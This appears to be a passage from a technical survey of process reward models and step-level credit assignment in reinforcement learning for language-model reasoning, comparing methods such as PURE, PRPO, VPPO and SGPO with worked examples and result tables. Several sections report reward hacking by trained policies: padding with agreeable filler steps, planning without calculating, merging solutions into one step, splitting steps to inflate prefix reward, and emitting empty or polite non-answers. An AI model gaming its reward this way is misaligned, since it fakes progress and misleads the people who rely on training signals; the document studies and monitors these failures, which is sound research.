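Repeated assessments can disagree even with a fixed prompt, so they are usually combined by a vote. For StepWiser, a vote over eight assessments raised F1 by only 1.3 to 2.2 points. Xiong and colleagues attribute the small gain to the verdict having only two possible values, but a likelier explanation is that the judge repeats the same mistakes. If a judge were right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority of seven verdicts would be right 97% of the time. The repetition grew worse during reinforcement learning, as the four assessments of a step increasingly agreed and the training signal disappeared.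 Loosening the clipping limit on probability increases kept the assessments more varied. In CAPO, using a vote instead of a single critique raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 0.4 points.

A wrong step can also persuade a judge because it sounds plausible. In one of Khalifa and colleagues' examples, an untrained judge noticed that a geometry proof lacked justification in several places, then accepted it because the answer might be right. Two kinds of training reduce such leniency:

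- ThinkPRM's fine-tuning raised the F1 of the 14-billion-parameter judge from 72.8 to 87.3, though this also reflects fewer unusable outputs.
- Xiong and colleagues trained StepWiser on equal numbers of good and bad steps. Without this balance, it learned to approve most steps, and its F1 fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

Khalifa and colleagues saw that once a judge had called one step wrong, it became more likely to reject the steps after it. CAPO's instruction to check every step independently addresses this problem, but Xie and colleagues give no figures for its effect.

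Training against a judge rewards the policy for producing steps that the judge approves. When Xie and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong step from 1 to 5, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to write long sequences of simple, correct steps. Its average reward per token rose while its accuracy fell. Its average score on three mathematics sets was 23.2% with a penalty of 5 and 25.9% with a penalty of 1, which is smaller than the reward for a right answer.

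Repeated checking helps catch subtle errors if the judge can sometimes detect them. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a gap in a proof, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the judge can't detect that kind of gap, the proof will pass all 64 analyses, and the automatic labelling in *DeepSeekMath-V2* will record it as correct.

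## Turning step scores into a stable training signal

Once a reward model or judge has scored the steps of a response, a formula has to turn the scores into advantages. With the same reward model, a policy can improve for hundreds of updates under one formula, while another formula causes training collapse, a sudden and lasting fall in accuracy, after 25 updates.

Suppose a PRM scores good steps above zero and bad steps below it, and gives the four steps of the failed ticket response +0.8, +0.7, −0.6 and −0.5. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with its own reward and all the reward that follows. This total is the return. Without discounting, the return of step $t$ in a response of $n$ steps is

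$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i$$

and the advantage is the return minus a baseline.

### Adding up the scores

An early example of this summed form is the process-supervised GRPO that Shao and colleagues tried in *DeepSeekMath*, alongside GRPO with outcome rewards. A PRM scores every step of every response in the group. If $R$ is the set of all these scores and $r_{i,j}$ is the score of step $j$ in response $i$, a token $t$ in step $k$ gets the advantage

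$$\hat A_{i,t} = \sum_{j\ge k}\frac{r_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

The table omits the normalisation to show the effect of the sum alone. The last column gives an alternative based on the lowest score.

| Step | Score | Summed return | Summed return after adding two harmless lines | Minimum form, with or without the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 tickets | +0.8 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.6 |
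| 2. 6 × 12 = 72 | +0.7 | −0.4 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| 3. 72 + 10 = 82 | −0.6 | −1.1 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| 4. The answer is 82 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.1 | 0 |

The policy can raise the sum of step scores without making progress on the problem. If it ends the response with two filler lines, such as a remark that it has used all the information, and each scores +0.8, the return at every earlier step rises by 1.6. The faulty addition then has a return of +0.5, and with a baseline near zero, training would make that step more probable. The minimum score stays at −0.6 however many such lines the policy adds.

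Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on a reward for the right answer plus step scores between 0 and 1, so every extra step raised the return. After one pass through the training data, accuracy on MATH had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%, while a policy trained with only the right-answer reward reached 30.6%. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy wrote headings such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, then single words and an emoji. The return for this response was 146, while the reward for a right answer was 5.

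Normalising the scores as in *DeepSeekMath* only delayed the failure. Accuracy fell from 29.7% after the second pass to 12.4% after the fifth. Normalisation subtracts the group's average, so a step counts in a response's favour only if it scores above that average. Unobjectionable filler can still score that high. A correct but difficult calculation that scores 0.6 in a group averaging 0.7 counts against the response, so the policy can gain by leaving it out.

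The summed form can work if the scores limit how much reward a model can gain by padding its reasoning. *PAMT* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reason before they translate specialised texts. The reward for reasoning step $k$ is $\phi_k - \phi_{k-1}$, where $\phi_k$ is the log-probability that a frozen model gives a reference translation after that step. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate values cancel, so the return from step $k$ onwards is $\phi_n - \phi_{k-1}$, where $n$ is the final step. A harmless line that leaves $\phi$ unchanged receives no reward.

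In an ablation, removing the step rewards lowered BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference translations, from 29.8 to 28.5 on the subject areas used in training. The update depended mainly on the reward for the finished translation, which was about 1.7, while the step rewards were about −0.16.

### PURE and the lowest score

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum for most of the reward hacking that PRMs cause. Their alternative, PURE, which Cheng and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, starts from the way people use PRMs to select answers. Best-of-$N$ selection often ranks solutions by their lowest step score, so PURE trains the policy to raise that score:

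$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)\right]$$

If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The steps before $w$ share its score because they led to it. Those after $w$ get nothing because they did not affect the minimum.

To avoid rewriting the code that computes returns, PURE transforms the scores first and then adds them up as usual:

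$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As in the weakest-link PRM, the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour the worst steps. For the ticket response, the returns are:

| Step | Score | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.1$ | $T$ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 tickets | +0.8 | −0.27 | −0.57 | −0.6 |
| 2. 6 × 12 = 72 | +0.7 | −0.36 | −0.57 | −0.6 |
| 3. 72 + 10 = 82 | −0.6 | −0.43 | −0.57 | −0.6 |
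| 4. The answer is 82 | −0.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues use $T = 0.1$. Their evidence that it beats 0.01 and 1 is doubtful, because the scores they list for it are identical to those of a differently trained model in their main results.

At this temperature, the two correct steps get the same penalty as the error. PURE therefore locates the mistake hardly better than GRPO, except that it mostly avoids penalizing step 4. Its main benefit is that the return always stays within the range of a single step score.

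Each transformed score goes to the last token of its step, and all other tokens get 0. For $K$ responses to a prompt, the advantage of token $t$ in response $i$ is

$$A_{i,t} = r_i^{v} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne i} r_k^{v} + G^{*}_{i,t} - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{(K-1)N}\sum_{k\ne i}\sum_{l=1}^{N} G^{*}_{k,l}$$

where $r^v$ is the verifiable reward, $G^*$ the return from the transformed scores, and $N$ the maximum length of 8,192 tokens. Dividing by a fixed $N$ keeps the baseline $b_i$ from favouring short or long responses. It also keeps the baseline small. If responses are about 800 tokens long, $b_i$ is at most a tenth of their average return, so the sign of the process part mostly follows the sign of the lowest step score.

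### Training with the minimum form

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it on three Qwen2.5 models. The policies practised on about 8,000 MATH problems with eight responses per prompt. One version of each policy used only verifiable rewards, another only the PRM, and a third used the PRM for every problem and the known answers for a random tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics sets:

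| Base model | Before training | Verifiable rewards | PRM only | PRM and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

With the summed form, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not the reward included some known answers. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, below the base model's 39.5%. With the minimum form, training remained stable for more than 200 steps in both cases, and it reached the same MATH500 accuracy as training on verifiable rewards in about 30% as many steps.

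The PRM-only version failed later, at step 270, when its reward kept rising but its share of right answers began to fall sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every PRM-only experiment. Including about 800 known answers prevented it in the main run.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 53.3% across the five benchmarks, 5.0 points higher than with verifiable rewards alone, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC 2023. Its score there rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, a difference of nine problems out of 40. Its average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points.

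Each score comes from one response per problem under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps for 500 steps and report the best of the ten from each run. On a small set of problems, that best score is likely to include some luck.

The general 7-billion-parameter model provides better evidence. Its 3.8-point lead over training with verifiable rewards includes gains of 4 to 5 points on each of MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. Half of the smaller model's 2.7-point lead comes from solving two more AIME problems.

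### How policies exploited the PRM

Under the summed form, the policy learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. In one training example, about rotating a complex number, the first three steps described the approach and the other six calculated. The PRM scored the planning steps higher, and summing widened the gap, giving them advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and all six calculation steps negative ones. Another response, to a trigonometry problem, listed seven stages of a solution without putting numbers into any of them.

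A second kind of hacking came from a different baseline, which subtracted the average step score of the other responses once for every step. Suppose the average is 0.2 and two responses, one with two steps and one with six, each have a total score of 0.6. The first gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but the second gets 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. The PRM treated text between blank lines as one step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and put its whole solution into a single step. The baseline with the fixed length $N$ removed this incentive.

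The policies trained only on the PRM eventually stopped answering and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even if no solution follows.

Scoring a response by its lowest step score probably encourages the model to leave steps out, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If each step independently has a 95% chance of a passing score from the PRM, all ten steps of a real solution pass only about 60% of the time, while a single polite line passes 95% of the time. Summing the step scores instead rewards unnecessary steps. Rewarding the right answer counters the tendency to leave steps out, because an empty response never earns that reward.

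The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats biased credit assignment as a cause of reward hacking separate from biases such as a preference for long answers. The baseline that penalised extra steps fits this description. Empty responses arise partly from a weakness in the PRM itself, so changing the formula can delay them but is unlikely to prevent them.

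### Collapse from repetitive correct answers

Verifiable rewards do not always prevent training from collapsing either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards and again included known answers for a tenth of the problems. Qwen2.5-7B trained normally until step 360 and collapsed at step 365.

Wrong responses had always been longer and more repetitive than right ones, without harming training. At step 361, some responses with the right answer were also long and highly repetitive for the first time. The answer checker gave them the full reward, so the update reinforced the repetition. The collapse took about five training steps, each a single gradient update.

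Cheng and colleagues measured repetition by comparing the text starting at each position with the text starting at every other position and recording how long the two stayed identical. They called a response highly repetitive if its score exceeded 0.2. Giving such responses a reward of 0 barely helped, because the policy began to repeat itself in different words, which the measure did not detect.

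This explanation fits the order of events, but the attempted remedy did not confirm it. A test that removed all repetitive right answers, including the reworded ones, would be more convincing. The doubled process rewards may also have contributed, since the main run with normal weights remained stable.

### Clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues keep the sum but change the scores that go into it. Their first method, clipping, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and allows no positive rewards:

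$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A step that scores above the threshold gets 0, so agreeable filler earns nothing. Their second method, differencing, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

$$r_k^{\text{diff}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < n-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = n-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = n \end{cases}$$

When we add up these differences from step $k$ onwards, the later scores cancel and only $r_k$ remains. The last step gets no process reward because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. The subtraction is in the opposite order from potential-based shaping, so the step's own score stays in the update instead of becoming just a baseline.

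With $\eta = 0.7$, the returns for the failed ticket response are:

| Step | Score | Clipping | Differencing | Clipping, then differencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 tickets | +0.8 | −2.5 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 2. 6 × 12 = 72 | +0.7 | −2.5 | +0.7 | 0 |
| 3. 72 + 10 = 82 | −0.6 | −2.5 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| 4. The answer is 82 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping alone also penalizes every step before the errors. With differencing alone, a harmless extra line is still rewarded, though it no longer raises the returns of earlier steps. Combining the two puts the entire process penalty on the faulty addition. The combination would not penalize an error in the last step, but the solution should then lose the reward for a correct answer.

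Gao and colleagues also compared simpler remedies on solutions they had padded with meaningless or repeated steps. The padded solution could still earn a higher reward than the original, whether they applied a fixed penalty per step or divided the reward by length.

In training, clipping and differencing prevented collapse. These are the results on MATH for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with greedy decoding and with random sampling:

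| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With clipped step scores | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| With differenced step scores | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The combination's 0.9-point lead in greedy accuracy amounts to 43 of 5,000 problems, about the size of the sampling error. More convincingly, across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the combination improved on the right-answer reward in every measure except one model's greedy accuracy. The experiments therefore show clearly that these changes stop the damage from summing PRM scores, but it is less clear how much the step scores then add.

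### Aligning step scores with the outcome

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, avoid both the sum and the minimum. Process relative policy optimisation (PRPO) gives each token the score of its own segment, shifted by the outcome:

$$A_t = \frac{r_{s(t)} - 0.5}{0.289} + R - \bar R$$

Here $r_{s(t)}$ is the PRM's score, between 0 and 1, for the segment that contains token $t$. $R$ is the outcome reward and $\bar R$ is its average over the group. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution on [0, 1].

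On this scale, the ticket scores become 0.9, 0.85, 0.2 and 0.25. If right answers earn +1, wrong answers earn −1, and half of the group is right, the outcome part for the failed response is −1. The four advantages are then +0.38, +0.21, −2.04 and −1.87, so the correct steps of the failed response get a small positive update.

The outcome part is essential. When Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on step scores alone, its responses became shorter and eventually became meaningless strings. They suggest that below-average early steps make the policy less likely to reach later good ones. For example, ten tokens at −0.2 followed by one at +1 give a total of −1, which lowers the probability of the whole passage. They call their mathematical argument for this incomplete, but it fits the shortening they observed.

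The fixed constants matter too. When Ding and colleagues instead normalised the scores by the group's own mean and standard deviation, accuracy on MATH first rose and then dropped to nearly 0% from the sixth epoch (pass through the training data). Their results table doesn't show this collapse. It lists 64.0% for this version and 64.4% for the fixed constants, presumably because early stopping picked a checkpoint from before the drop.

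PRPO divides each response into segments at up to five tokens where the policy was most uncertain, with the boundaries at least ten tokens apart. Segments of equal length lowered final accuracy to 29.8%, and random segments lowered it to 2.4%. Ding and colleagues suggest that badly placed boundaries put correct and incorrect reasoning in the same segment, so any single score misleads the policy about part of it. The PRM may also give unreliable scores to text that stops mid-thought.

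They compared PRPO with GRPO, with their own run of PURE, and with a simpler method that adds the average step score to the outcome reward. The scores are for 500 MATH problems:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.2% | 69.8% |
| GRPO with the average step score | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| PURE | 64.2% | 71.4% |
| PRPO | 64.4% | 72.0% |

PRPO solves one more problem than PURE with the smaller model and three more with the larger. Most of the gain over GRPO also appears when the PRM contributes only one number per response, so the PRM's information seems to help more than how that information is distributed over the steps.

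Even the gain over GRPO is uncertain, because early stopping ended the smaller model's GRPO run after two epochs and its PRPO run after eight. All methods except PURE also penalized responses longer than 1,024 tokens by one point per 1,024 tokens of total length, so a correct 1,100-token answer would earn about −0.07 instead of +1. This penalty discourages padding by itself, so the experiments cannot show how stable PRPO would be without it.

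With the PRM, each training step of the smaller model took 80.8 seconds instead of 46.8. If PURE's overhead is similar, running it for 30% as many steps would take about half as long as training on verifiable rewards, not counting the GPUs that run the PRM.

### The step rewards already in GRPO

One way to prevent a policy from exploiting a PRM is to train without one. Sullivan and Koller proved that GRPO implicitly gives a shared opening the average reward of the responses that contain it, and they argue that developers may not need explicit step rewards. These implicit rewards come directly from the answer checker, so the policy cannot inflate them with agreeable filler.

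Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in the implicit rewards. GRPO multiplies the update for a shared opening by the number of responses that contain it. In the earlier ticket example, one successful and two failed responses share steps 1 and 2. This opening has an average advantage of −1/3, but its three copies together contribute −1. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's update by the number of responses that share it, which reduces the penalty here to −1/3 but does not remove it.

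Text that the policy writes more often should have more influence on an estimate of its average reward, so the multiplication is not simply a mistake. Dividing by the count gives rare continuations extra weight, which may help exploration but changes what the update optimises.

In an artificial test, a small model chose between left and right four times, and the best path shared its first move with heavily penalised paths. In one version, the model trained with GRPO found the best path early on but no longer took it by the end of training, while the model trained with λ-GRPO ended up taking it 75% of the time on average over five runs.

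Across five mathematics sets, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained without a KL penalty averaged 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with GRPO, which was below its score of 51.8% before training. With a KL penalty, the averages were 57.4% and 53.9%. Three additional AIME problems accounted for 2.0 points of that 3.5-point gain, and accuracy on MATH500 was lower with λ-GRPO (83.4%) than with GRPO (86.6%). A 1-billion-parameter Llama model did better with λ-GRPO in one of two comparisons. Sullivan and Koller did not test their method against an explicit PRM, so their results do not show that the implicit rewards can replace one.

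### What to monitor

A rising reward cannot show whether training is healthy, because it also rises during reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues tracked about 20 quantities. The following would have revealed most of the failures described above:

| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward and share of right answers | The first rises while the second falls | Reward hacking |
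| Number of steps per response | It grows without a gain in accuracy | Padding with agreeable steps |
| Tokens per step | They rise sharply while the number of steps falls to one | A baseline that penalises extra steps |
| Response length | It shrinks towards zero | Empty answers, or penalties on necessary steps |
| Average step score in the group | It rises until ordinary correct steps fall below it | Normalisation that turns good steps into bad ones |
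| Repetition and responses cut off at the length limit | Both appear among right answers | Collapse within a few updates |
| Accuracy on held-out problems | It falls after an early peak | A collapse that the best checkpoint conceals |

The share of correct answers is worth recording even when it is not part of the reward. Cheng and colleagues recorded it in their PRM-only runs, so they could date the reward hacking to step 270.

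Length and repetition should be tracked separately for correct and incorrect responses. Before the collapse at step 365, repetition was already common among incorrect responses, so an average over all responses could have hidden its first appearance among correct ones. This warning came only about five updates before the collapse, so a check every 50 steps would probably have missed it.

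## Penalising only what follows the first error

*Save the Good Prefix*, by Liu and colleagues, argues for using a PRM to locate the first error in a failed response instead of scoring every step for the policy to maximise. Anyone who can solve the ticket problem can confirm that the first error is in step 3, but nobody can say whether "6 × 12 = 72" deserves a score of 0.7 or 0.9. Developers can use benchmarks such as ProcessBench to measure how often a PRM locates the first error correctly before they train on its output.

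### How VPPO assigns credit

Liu and colleagues' method, published in January 2026, is verifiable prefix policy optimisation (VPPO). One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a problem and numbers its steps.
2. A program checks the final answers.
3. A fixed 7-billion-parameter PRM reads each wrong response. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error, and the steps before it are the good prefix.
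4. The last token of a right response earns 1. In a wrong response, the last token of the rewarded prefix earns $\alpha = 0.5$. All other tokens earn 0.

The rewarded prefix $P_i$ is all or part of the good prefix. Adding up the rewards from token $t$ of response $i$ onwards gives the return

$$G_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is right} \\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and } t \text{ is in } P_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

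The average return over the tokens of a response is $\bar G_i$, which is 1 for a right response and $\alpha|P_i|/|o_i|$ for a wrong one. For a group of $n$ responses, the advantage is

$$\hat A_{i,t} = G_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}(\bar G_1,\dots,\bar G_n)$$

An optional floor replaces any negative advantage in the rewarded prefix with 0.

Take one right response to the ticket problem and the failed one, with steps of equal length, and reward the whole good prefix. The failed response has an average return of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25, so the group mean is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625:

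| Tokens | Outcome reward only | VPPO | VPPO with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right response | +0.5 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Steps 1 and 2 of the failed response | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Steps 3 and 4 of the failed response | −0.5 | −0.625 | −0.625 |

PURE would penalise steps 1 and 2 as much as the error, whereas VPPO barely penalises them. If both responses open with the same words, the updates to that opening cancel under the outcome reward but add up to +0.25 under VPPO. VPPO therefore makes the policy more likely to write a correct opening, even one that doesn't raise its chance of success.

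VPPO can also learn from a group in which every response fails. If both responses had the error in step 3, the mean would be 0.25. Steps 1 and 2 would get +0.25, and the rest −0.25.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would be risky here. Suppose four wrong responses have average returns of 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.26. Their standard deviation is 0.007, so dividing by it would turn an advantage of 0.25 into 35. VPPO therefore only subtracts the mean.

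### How much of a failed response is correct

VPPO is worthwhile only if failed responses contain enough correct work to keep. The same PRM produced the earlier figure of 34% for the average good prefix, using a 4-billion-parameter model's responses from the first three epochs of training. On 300 of the model's responses, the PRM placed the first error in the same place as OpenAI's o1 60% of the time, earlier 25% of the time and later 9% of the time. If o1 was usually right, the true good prefixes are somewhat longer on average.

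Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model could reach a correct answer by continuing from the good prefix of a failed attempt. The model attempted each of the 30 AIME 2025 questions 32 times, and they sampled 32 continuations from each such prefix. For eight questions, all 32 original attempts failed but at least one continuation succeeded. For one question, at least one original attempt succeeded but no continuation did.

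This comparison favours the prefixes, because 32 failed attempts lead to 1,024 continuations. If the model solved a question 0.3% of the time, there would be a 91% chance that all 32 attempts fail, but a 95% chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds. The rescues could therefore come from the extra sampling. In the *InT* experiments on hard olympiad problems, continuing from a good prefix was no more successful than starting again.

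### Step inflation and the shorter prefix

Rewarding the whole good prefix let the policy increase its reward without reasoning better. The method recognises a step by the literal label "Step" and a number, so the policy can split a long step that contains an error into many short ones. The harmless parts then come before the first error and are rewarded. On one algebra problem, a policy trained this way wrote 26 steps, while a policy trained with a shorter rewarded prefix wrote 4.

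Liu and colleagues address this by leaving the end of the good prefix unrewarded. They cut as many tokens as the question contains, and if the good prefix is shorter than that, the response earns no prefix reward. In the ticket problem, steps 1 and 2 together are about as long as the question, so little or nothing would remain to reward.

The length of the question has no obvious connection to how finely a policy splits its steps. But the exact cut seems to matter little. Average accuracy on eight mathematics sets was:

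| Rewarded prefix | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 33.7% |
| Whole good prefix | 34.4% |
| Without the last tokens, equal in number to 10% of the response | 34.5% |
| Without its last 200 tokens | 34.9% |
| Without as many tokens as the question has | 35.4% |

### Results on Qwen3 models

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on the same eight sets, with 16 responses per problem. The "4B" column is for a model that already follows instructions, used without its long-reasoning mode.

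| Training | 4B base | 8B base | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| GRPO | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| GRPO, subtracting the mean only | 34.0% | 37.0% | 43.6% |
| GRPO with the average PRM score added | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| GRPO with the fraction of correct steps | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| VPPO without the floor | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.0% |
| VPPO with the floor | 34.7% | 37.2% | 44.8% |

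For the 4B model with mean-only GRPO, the paper prints an average of 43.3%, but the eight scores it lists average 43.6%.

VPPO's reported gains over GRPO are 1.4 to 1.9 points. Mean-only GRPO is the fairer baseline because, like VPPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and VPPO leads it by 1.0 to 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues also decided separately for the base models and the instruction-following one whether to use the floor, apparently from these same test results. With the other choice, the lead would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4 points.

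For the 8-billion-parameter model, most of VPPO's lead over mean-only GRPO comes from one competition, HMMT February 2025, where it scored 12.9% against 6.7%. On the other seven test sets, its lead averages 0.3 points. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so the results suggest a small improvement but do not establish one.

They attribute the floor's effect to the quality of the prefixes. A stronger model's prefixes are worth protecting, while a weaker model benefits if its prefixes can still lose probability when many other responses in the group are correct.

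With the prefix reward, the policy no longer discards a promising opening after one failed attempt, so it should also preserve alternative approaches. Pass@$K$, the chance of solving a problem at least once in $K$ attempts, measures this. Liu and colleagues estimated it from 256 responses to each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025. The table gives Pass@128 and includes a method that optimises Pass@$K$ directly.

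| Training | 4B base | 8B base | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 48.6% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 49.9% | 53.3% | 68.1% |
| Pass@$K$ optimisation | 54.6% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| VPPO | 53.4% | 59.9% | 70.6% |

VPPO does about as well as the specialised method here and beats it by 1.7 to 5.2 points on single attempts. Its lead over GRPO amounts to one to four of the 60 problems. With 8 or 16 attempts, the instruction-following model does slightly worse when trained with VPPO than with GRPO.

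Other ablations support the design. Dividing by the standard deviation lowered VPPO's average for every model, with or without the floor. For the 4-billion-parameter base model, prefix rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gave almost the same accuracy, but 0.9 lowered it to 33.0%, below GRPO's. The PRM adds only about 10% to the time per training step.

### The tree-search theorem

Liu and colleagues also prove that prefix rewards can make learning exponentially faster. They model a problem as a tree with $H$ steps and two possible moves at each step, where exactly one path leads to the right answer. The policy starts by choosing at random. Let $N$ be the number of responses needed, on average, to reach a success rate of at least $1-\epsilon$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. Then, up to constant factors,

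$$N_{\text{outcome}} \ge \frac{2^H}{\eta H}, \qquad N_{\text{prefix}} \le \frac{H}{\eta\alpha}\log\frac{H}{\epsilon}$$

With an outcome reward, the policy learns only when it happens to take the whole correct path. After $m$ such successes, its chance of the right move at each step is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta m}}$$

and its chance of taking the whole path is this number to the power $H$. For 20 steps, the first success takes about a million attempts on average ($2^{20}$). With a prefix reward, every response that begins with the right move reinforces that move, and half of the responses do so from the start. Once the first move is reliable, most responses reach the second, and so on.

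The proof assumes a PRM that never misplaces the error. It also uses a simplified update that neither subtracts the group mean nor shortens the prefix, so it doesn't cover the algorithm in the experiments. The assumption of a random starting policy matters even more, because a pretrained policy that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time already solves the problem in 12% of attempts and could learn plenty from outcome rewards. Finally, the proof defines a correct move in the tree as a move towards the answer, which excludes steps that are correct but don't help reach the answer.

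### Rewarding the fraction of correct steps

An earlier method also locates the first error but turns the location into one reward for the whole response. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, use a judge model with access to a reference solution, and take a majority vote over several judgements. If $f$ is the fraction of steps before the first error, a wrong response earns

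$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(f-0.5)}}$$

and a right one earns 1. The method, SGPO, uses this reward only in groups where every response is wrong, and only in the first three of twelve epochs. Elsewhere it is ordinary GRPO.

Suppose one ticket response fails at step 3 and another at step 1. Their rewards are 0.5 and 0.007, which GRPO normalises to advantages of +1 and −1:

| Tokens | SGPO | VPPO, whole good prefix |
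|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 of the response that fails at step 3 | +1 | +0.375 |
| Steps 3 and 4 of the same response | +1 | −0.125 |
| Response that fails at step 1 | −1 | −0.125 |

SGPO reinforces "72 + 10 = 82" as strongly as the correct steps, because the response is better than the one it is compared with. *CoRPO* (2025) gives an example of the same problem in ordinary GRPO with graded rewards, where a failed response gets a positive advantage.

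Even so, SGPO's average score over nine mathematics sets was 0.7 to 2.5 points higher than GRPO's for each of the five models that Chen and colleagues tested. In a separate offline test, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on groups without a right answer, and its score on AMC 2023 rose from 64.2% to 69.5%. Training only on right answers gave 66.9%. They estimate that the judge adds at most 2.5% to the total training time.

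They also prove that SGPO learns faster than GRPO at every iteration, but only for a problem with two steps, two options per step and a perfect judge. They acknowledge that the method helps less when responses go wrong early, and that the signal disappears if all responses fail at the same point.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this reward did worse than GRPO on both base models, but the comparison may be unfair to SGPO. Liu and colleagues report using different constants, which they got from SGPO's authors by email. With those constants, the formula in Liu and colleagues' paper gives a response with half of its steps correct a reward of about 0.0000003 instead of 0.5.

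### Offline precursors

Before these methods, researchers used first errors to build preference pairs. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, start from the correct steps $s_{<k}$ of a failed response and pair the wrong next step $s^l$ with a right one, $s^w$. The loss is that of DPO applied to this one step:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^w\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^w\mid x,s_{<k})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^l\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^l\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)$$

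In the ticket problem, steps 1 and 2 are correct, so they would be the shared context and get neither a reward nor a penalty. Training would favour "72 − 10 = 62" over "72 + 10 = 82" as the next step.

Lai and colleagues raised the MATH accuracy of models with over 70 billion parameters by almost 3%, using 10,000 pairs and fewer than 500 training steps. Correct steps written by the model itself worked better than those written by people or GPT-4, which the model would have been unlikely to produce. This agrees with the later finding in *InT* that small corrections close to the model's own text work best.

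Xu, Mao and colleagues, in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first erroneous one and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. They instead weight every step by a learned score. *GPO* (2025) trains on pairs of continuations, preferring the one with the higher advantage under the reference model, and proves that this training is equivalent to a form of advantage-weighted reinforcement learning.

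In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for the token after which a response can no longer succeed, rather than for the first error. They sampled 64 continuations after every token of 200 failed responses. The critical token is the first one where no continuation succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% for all later tokens. In one response, this token was the word "owed", and replacing it with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely. When the model was forced to choose a different token at the critical position, about 30% of its continuations succeeded.

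Resampling at every token is too expensive for training, so Lin and colleagues fine-tune one model on right responses and another on wrong ones. If these assign token $t$ the probabilities $P^+_t$ and $P^-_t$, its score $s_t$ is

$$\log s_t = 2\log P^+_t - \log P^-_t - \log Z$$

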